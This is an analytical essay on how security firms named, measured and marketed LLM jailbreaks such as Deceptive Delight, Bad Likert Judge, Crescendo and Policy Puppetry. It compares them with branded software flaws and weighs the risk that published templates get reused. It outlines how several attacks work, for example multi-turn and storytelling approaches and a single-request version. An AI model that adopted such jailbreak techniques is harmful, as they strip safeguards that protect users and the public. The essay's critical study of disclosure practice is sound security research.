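CIO's *Catchy nicknames prompt more patching of vulnerabilities* reports figures from Secunia, a Danish security firm, which suggest that vulnerabilities with names get patched in more products. Within 40 days of the Heartbleed news, more than 100 software makers had patched 600 products. Another round of OpenSSL fixes, in August 2014, got much less attention. Software makers initially patched 50 products, and the total was only 75 after 100 days. Secunia's research director, Kasper Lindgaard, considered the August flaw about as severe as Heartbleed, according to The Register's *Start stockpiling tinned beans and ammo* (2015).

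The comparison between 600 and 75 exaggerates the difference, because the August flaw affected fewer products. Lindgaard put the number at around 200, so software makers had patched about 38% of them. A third OpenSSL flaw, from June 2014, also counts against the theory, because it led to patches for 800 products despite being far less famous than Heartbleed. Perhaps software makers were still watching OpenSSL closely in June and had relaxed by August.

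Heartbleed made people look harder for other flaws in OpenSSL. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) counts about 4 reported flaws a year before Heartbleed, 30 a year from 2014 to 2016, and 7 a year from 2017 to 2019. Only five of the 91 flaws found in the peak years were in code written after Heartbleed, so researchers were mostly finding old mistakes. But Heartbleed was dangerous as well as famous, so the study can't show whether an equally dangerous flaw identified only by a number would have had the same effect.

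Red Hat doubts that names help. It argues that names made Spectre and Meltdown, two famous flaws in computer chips, easier to talk about but did not get them fixed more effectively. It also notes that a 2017 scan still found more than 200,000 devices vulnerable to Heartbleed. Cris Thomas of IBM's security audit team told Axios that IBM's testers rarely found Heartbleed any more, but still found two old Windows flaws, known only by their numbers, "all the time". Both could be right, since a scan of the whole internet will find neglected machines that nobody pays IBM to audit.

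Even if a name gets a flaw fixed faster, other flaws may have to wait. Chris Wysopal of the security firm Veracode told Axios that companies without a mature process fix branded flaws first because customers ask about them. CERT/CC's *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention* answers "Maybe" to the question of whether branded flaws are good or bad for security. It says that a name doesn't make a flaw technically more dangerous, but can force companies to move people onto it from other work.

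### Neutral names

In 2020 CERT/CC started Vulnonym, a project that gave each new CVE entry a random adjective-noun name, such as Privileged Ukulele, to keep the convenience of names without the sensationalism. Infosecurity Magazine's *CERT/CC Aims to Tackle FUD with New CVE-Naming Bot* reports a complaint by Leigh Metcalf of CERT/CC that discoverers often use sensational names to make their work more visible. According to SecurityWeek's *CERT/CC Seeks to Remove Fear Element From Named Vulnerabilities*, firms were unlikely to give up names with marketing value for random ones.

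Vulnonym would be no use for most jailbreaks, because they have no CVE number to convert. A blogger for the security firm Fortinet had earlier proposed adopting the World Health Organization's rules for naming diseases, and choosing names that describe a specific problem without exaggerating it. That would suit jailbreaks better. Disease names can do damage, as in 2009, when Egypt ordered the slaughter of 300,000 pigs in the belief that this would help stop swine flu, according to the Christian Science Monitor.

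By this standard, most of the jailbreak names are fairly good. Bad Likert Judge is clumsy, but a specialist can tell from it roughly how the technique works, and it is unlikely to frighten anyone else. Echo Chamber and Crescendo also describe what happens in the conversation. Skeleton Key is the worst, because it suggests a key to every lock, and Microsoft published no success rates to support that. Academic researchers name their attacks too, so the names alone don't distinguish marketing from research. The firms exaggerate mostly in the figures and headlines of their disclosures.

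### What the firms were selling

In HiddenLayer's post on Policy Puppetry, McCauley and colleagues write that the technique shows models can't monitor themselves for dangerous content, and that this "reinforces the need" for tools such as the HiddenLayer AI Security Platform. The post includes a picture of the platform detecting Policy Puppetry but gives no detection rate. Because HiddenLayer invented the attack, the picture is weak evidence that the platform would catch attacks invented by others. The argument supports using some filter outside the model, but not HiddenLayer's in particular.

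NeuralTrust says its engineers found Echo Chamber during routine tests of the company's own security platform. It then added the attack to two products, TrustGate, which screens traffic to and from AI models, and TrustTest, which attacks a customer's models to find weaknesses. In its press release, NeuralTrust says customers can use them to "simulate, detect, and neutralize" such attacks, but it gives no detection rate. It also says articles about Echo Chamber had reached more than 21 million readers a month, which is probably the total readership of the publications. The release is dated three days after the original announcement but already calls the technique a "worldwide benchmark", so NeuralTrust presumably added that passage later.

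Microsoft's advice on Skeleton Key recommended its own Azure services.

Palo Alto Networks was selling protection for AI systems before Unit 42 named its first jailbreak. Palo Alto Networks (2024) announced three products on 7 May:

- AI Access Security, which lets a company see and control how its employees use AI tools
- AI Security Posture Management, which looks for weaknesses in a company's models and the systems around them
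- AI Runtime Security, which protects AI applications in use against prompt injection and other attacks

The company said these products would become generally available over two quarters. Its financial year ends in July, so the second of those quarters ended on 31 October 2024, eight days after the Deceptive Delight post. The timing could easily be a coincidence, but Unit 42 published its research when its parent company had new products to sell.

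The following spring, Palo Alto Networks (2025) agreed to buy Protect AI, an AI security firm, and announced a combined platform called Prisma AIRS the same day. SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI* lists AI red teaming among the companies' combined capabilities. Palo Alto Networks was therefore now selling the kind of test that Unit 42 had been publishing. In October, Palo Alto Networks (2025) launched a second version of the platform and promoted it with the claim that only 6% of organisations had the guardrails to use AI securely. It has since bought Portkey, which it said would help secure AI agents.

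The price of Protect AI was not disclosed, according to FinTech Global's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI to bolster defence against AI threats*, so these purchases are better evidence of the company's direction than of the market's size. In its May 2024 announcement, Palo Alto Networks cited a Deloitte forecast that AI cybersecurity would be worth $102.78 billion by 2032. The company used that figure to introduce products that use AI for defence as well as products that protect AI, so the figure probably far overstates the market for stopping jailbreaks.

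Unit 42's posts vary in how much they advertise. The posts on Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge promote little beyond the group's incident response team, whose telephone numbers they list. The DeepSeek post, the one that named the developer and gave no success rates, recommends Palo Alto Networks' products and a paid assessment by Unit 42. It also warns about employees using unauthorised AI services, the problem that the company's AI Access Security product addresses.

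### Motive and method

A firm with a product to sell can still report a true result. Its commercial interest matters if it affects how the firm runs the test or which results it puts first, and the firms' choices did not all favour that interest.

| Choice | Effect on the headline |
|---|---|
| Unit 42 turned the filters off in both laboratory tests | Higher than for a filtered product |
| Unit 42 apparently left system prompt leakage out of its main Bad Likert Judge comparison | Higher |
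| NeuralTrust led with its four best categories | Higher |
| HiddenLayer recorded one "Yes" for each model | Hides all failed attempts |
| Unit 42 averaged repeated attempts for Deceptive Delight | Lower than if any success had counted |
| Unit 42 led with the average over eight models, not the best result | 65% instead of 80.6% |
| Unit 42 put the smaller of two conflicting figures in its Bad Likert Judge summary | "More than 60%" instead of 75 points |

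The second row matters because putting system prompt leakage back into the reconstructed figures for Bad Likert Judge lowers the average rise from about 63 percentage points to about 58. Unit 42 probably could not then have written "more than 60%".

Unit 42 published its Deceptive Delight results at stricter and looser thresholds too, and warned readers that success rates can mislead. A firm that only wanted to report the highest success rate would have had little reason to do either.

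Some of Unit 42's restraint also suits its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 says in both posts that most AI models are "safe and secure when operated responsibly and with caution". The caveat is reasonable, but a seller of AI security would also want customers to believe it, because companies that give up on AI don't need products to protect it. Palo Alto Networks' slogan for Prisma AIRS is that customers can "deploy AI bravely".

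Unit 42's finding that content filters stop most Bad Likert Judge attacks makes the jailbreak look less alarming, but it also supports the case for buying a filter. However, Unit 42 tested the filters that came with the AI services it was using, and its post doesn't recommend replacing them with a Palo Alto Networks product.

Unit 42 gave up some publicity by not naming the models, since a headline about a named chatbot would have attracted more readers. It may also have wanted to avoid quarrels with large technology companies whose services Palo Alto Networks' customers use, but this is a guess, as the only reasons Unit 42 gives are fairness and limited scope.

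A firm's commercial interest is generally a poor guide to the quality of its evidence, so readers will learn more by checking the method. Microsoft had at least as much to sell as the others, and its Crescendo paper has the best measurements of any of these disclosures. NeuralTrust first announced success rates above 90% in its best categories, and its researchers later reported 45% in a paper that others could check, though the firm's commercial interest was the same both times. Academic researchers also compete for attention, and some of their comparisons are unfair too.

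### What publication achieved

The names have been useful as vocabulary. Researchers at different institutions can test "Crescendo" and know they mean roughly the same attack, and Salminen and Swaroop could warn a law firm's clients about Bad Likert Judge without inventing their own description. Even Red Hat accepts that names make it easier to discuss a flaw.

Publication also led companies to add the techniques to testing tools. Microsoft added its own two techniques to PyRIT, and other companies adopted Unit 42's. Keysight, which makes test equipment, added Deceptive Delight to BreakingPoint, a product customers use to check whether their security controls detect or block attacks. According to Keysight's *Camouflage & Distraction*, the test came in an update released on 20 June 2025, eight months after Unit 42's post.

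Unit 42 described Deceptive Delight as a conversation of at least two turns. Keysight's researchers say they reproduced the attack and then found a way to fit it into a single request on a server running Grok. BreakingPoint uses the single-request version. Some models resist single messages much better than conversations, so a customer whose system passes BreakingPoint's "Deceptive Delight" test can't assume that it would withstand Unit 42's attack.

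Keysight's account is still the closest thing to outside confirmation of Deceptive Delight. It gives an example of a harmful response but no success rate, so it confirms that the attack can work but not that it works 65% of the time. Another security firm had published the technique to show its expertise, and Keysight used it to promote its own product, ending the page by recommending a paid subscription to its updates.

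A third possible benefit is pressure on developers. Heartbleed put pressure on software makers because customers knew which program had the flaw and could ask when it would be patched. Unit 42 didn't name the models in its laboratory tests, so readers could ask their suppliers little more than whether they knew of the attack. Microsoft and HiddenLayer listed models, which gave customers something more specific to ask about. Even so, it is hard to find a public example of a developer changing a model because another firm had named a jailbreak.

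### What publication may have cost

The main objection to publishing jailbreaks is that others can use them as ready-made attacks. HiddenLayer published a working template, NeuralTrust later released its code, and Microsoft added Crescendo to a free tool.

Software security offers some evidence on this. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that attackers start exploiting a flaw an average of 98 days earlier when someone publishes code for the attack before the patch is out, and that the early code doesn't help defenders. Among the flaws catalogued since 2017, 6.5% had published attack code, 3.7% showed signs of real attacks, and 1.3% had both. From these figures, the share of flaws that attackers exploited was

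1.3 / 6.5 = 20%

of those with published code, and

(3.7 − 1.3) / (100 − 6.5) ≈ 2.6%

of those without it. Publishing the code can't be responsible for the whole difference, because people tend to write attack code for the flaws that attackers would want anyway.

Publishing a jailbreak is in one respect riskier than publishing a software vulnerability, since there is usually no patch to wait for and using a template takes no programming skill. But a published jailbreak adds less to what misusers already have. In Unit 42's test of web products, ordinary storytelling worked better than Crescendo and Bad Likert Judge, so misusers didn't need either. Unit 42 also concedes in its DeepSeek post that much of the information it obtained is easy to find online, though it argues that a model can save an attacker time by putting that information together.

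HiddenLayer's position is the hardest to defend. McCauley and colleagues warned about models helping with mass-casualty weapons but published the template in the same post, which doesn't mention giving the developers time to respond. Either the warning was accurate and publishing the template was reckless, or the template was safe to publish, perhaps because the answers were unreliable or the information was available elsewhere, and the warning was inflated. The second seems more likely, given how poorly the template worked when other researchers tried it on OpenAI's open models.

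Inflated warnings can also do harm. Red Hat worries that the public will start ignoring warnings and miss the serious ones. It judged that only two of the many branded flaws of 2020 deserved extra explanation for its customers. Axios mentions cases in which people apparently promoted overhyped flaws to manipulate share prices.

Named jailbreaks can also draw attention away from more important problems, as famous software flaws do. Storytelling was a bigger weakness than Bad Likert Judge, but it was already known, like the old Windows flaws that IBM's testers kept finding, so nobody could announce it as a discovery. A developer who responds to headlines will work on Bad Likert Judge first.

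### Evidence of criminal use

Unit 42's three posts on these techniques describe what attackers could do, but none describes a criminal using one. Computer Weekly still reported the DeepSeek test as showing a weakness to jailbreaking techniques "used by malicious actors". Malicious actors may well use jailbreaks in general, since people certainly try them on deployed products, but Unit 42's test is not evidence that they do.

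The lack of documented cases in these posts isn't strong evidence that criminals ignore the techniques. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to write a phishing email leaves no trace of the method in the email. Only the company that runs the chatbot can see the conversation, and no company can see it if the criminal runs an open model on a private computer.

Developers could partly settle the question from their own records by counting the conversations that follow the Deceptive Delight pattern in the months before and after the post appeared on 23 October 2024. A sharp rise would show that people had copied the technique from the post, but security researchers and curious readers would account for some of it, so the developer would also have to check what the users asked for. If there was no rise, the fear of ready-made attacks would be much less convincing, at least for this technique.
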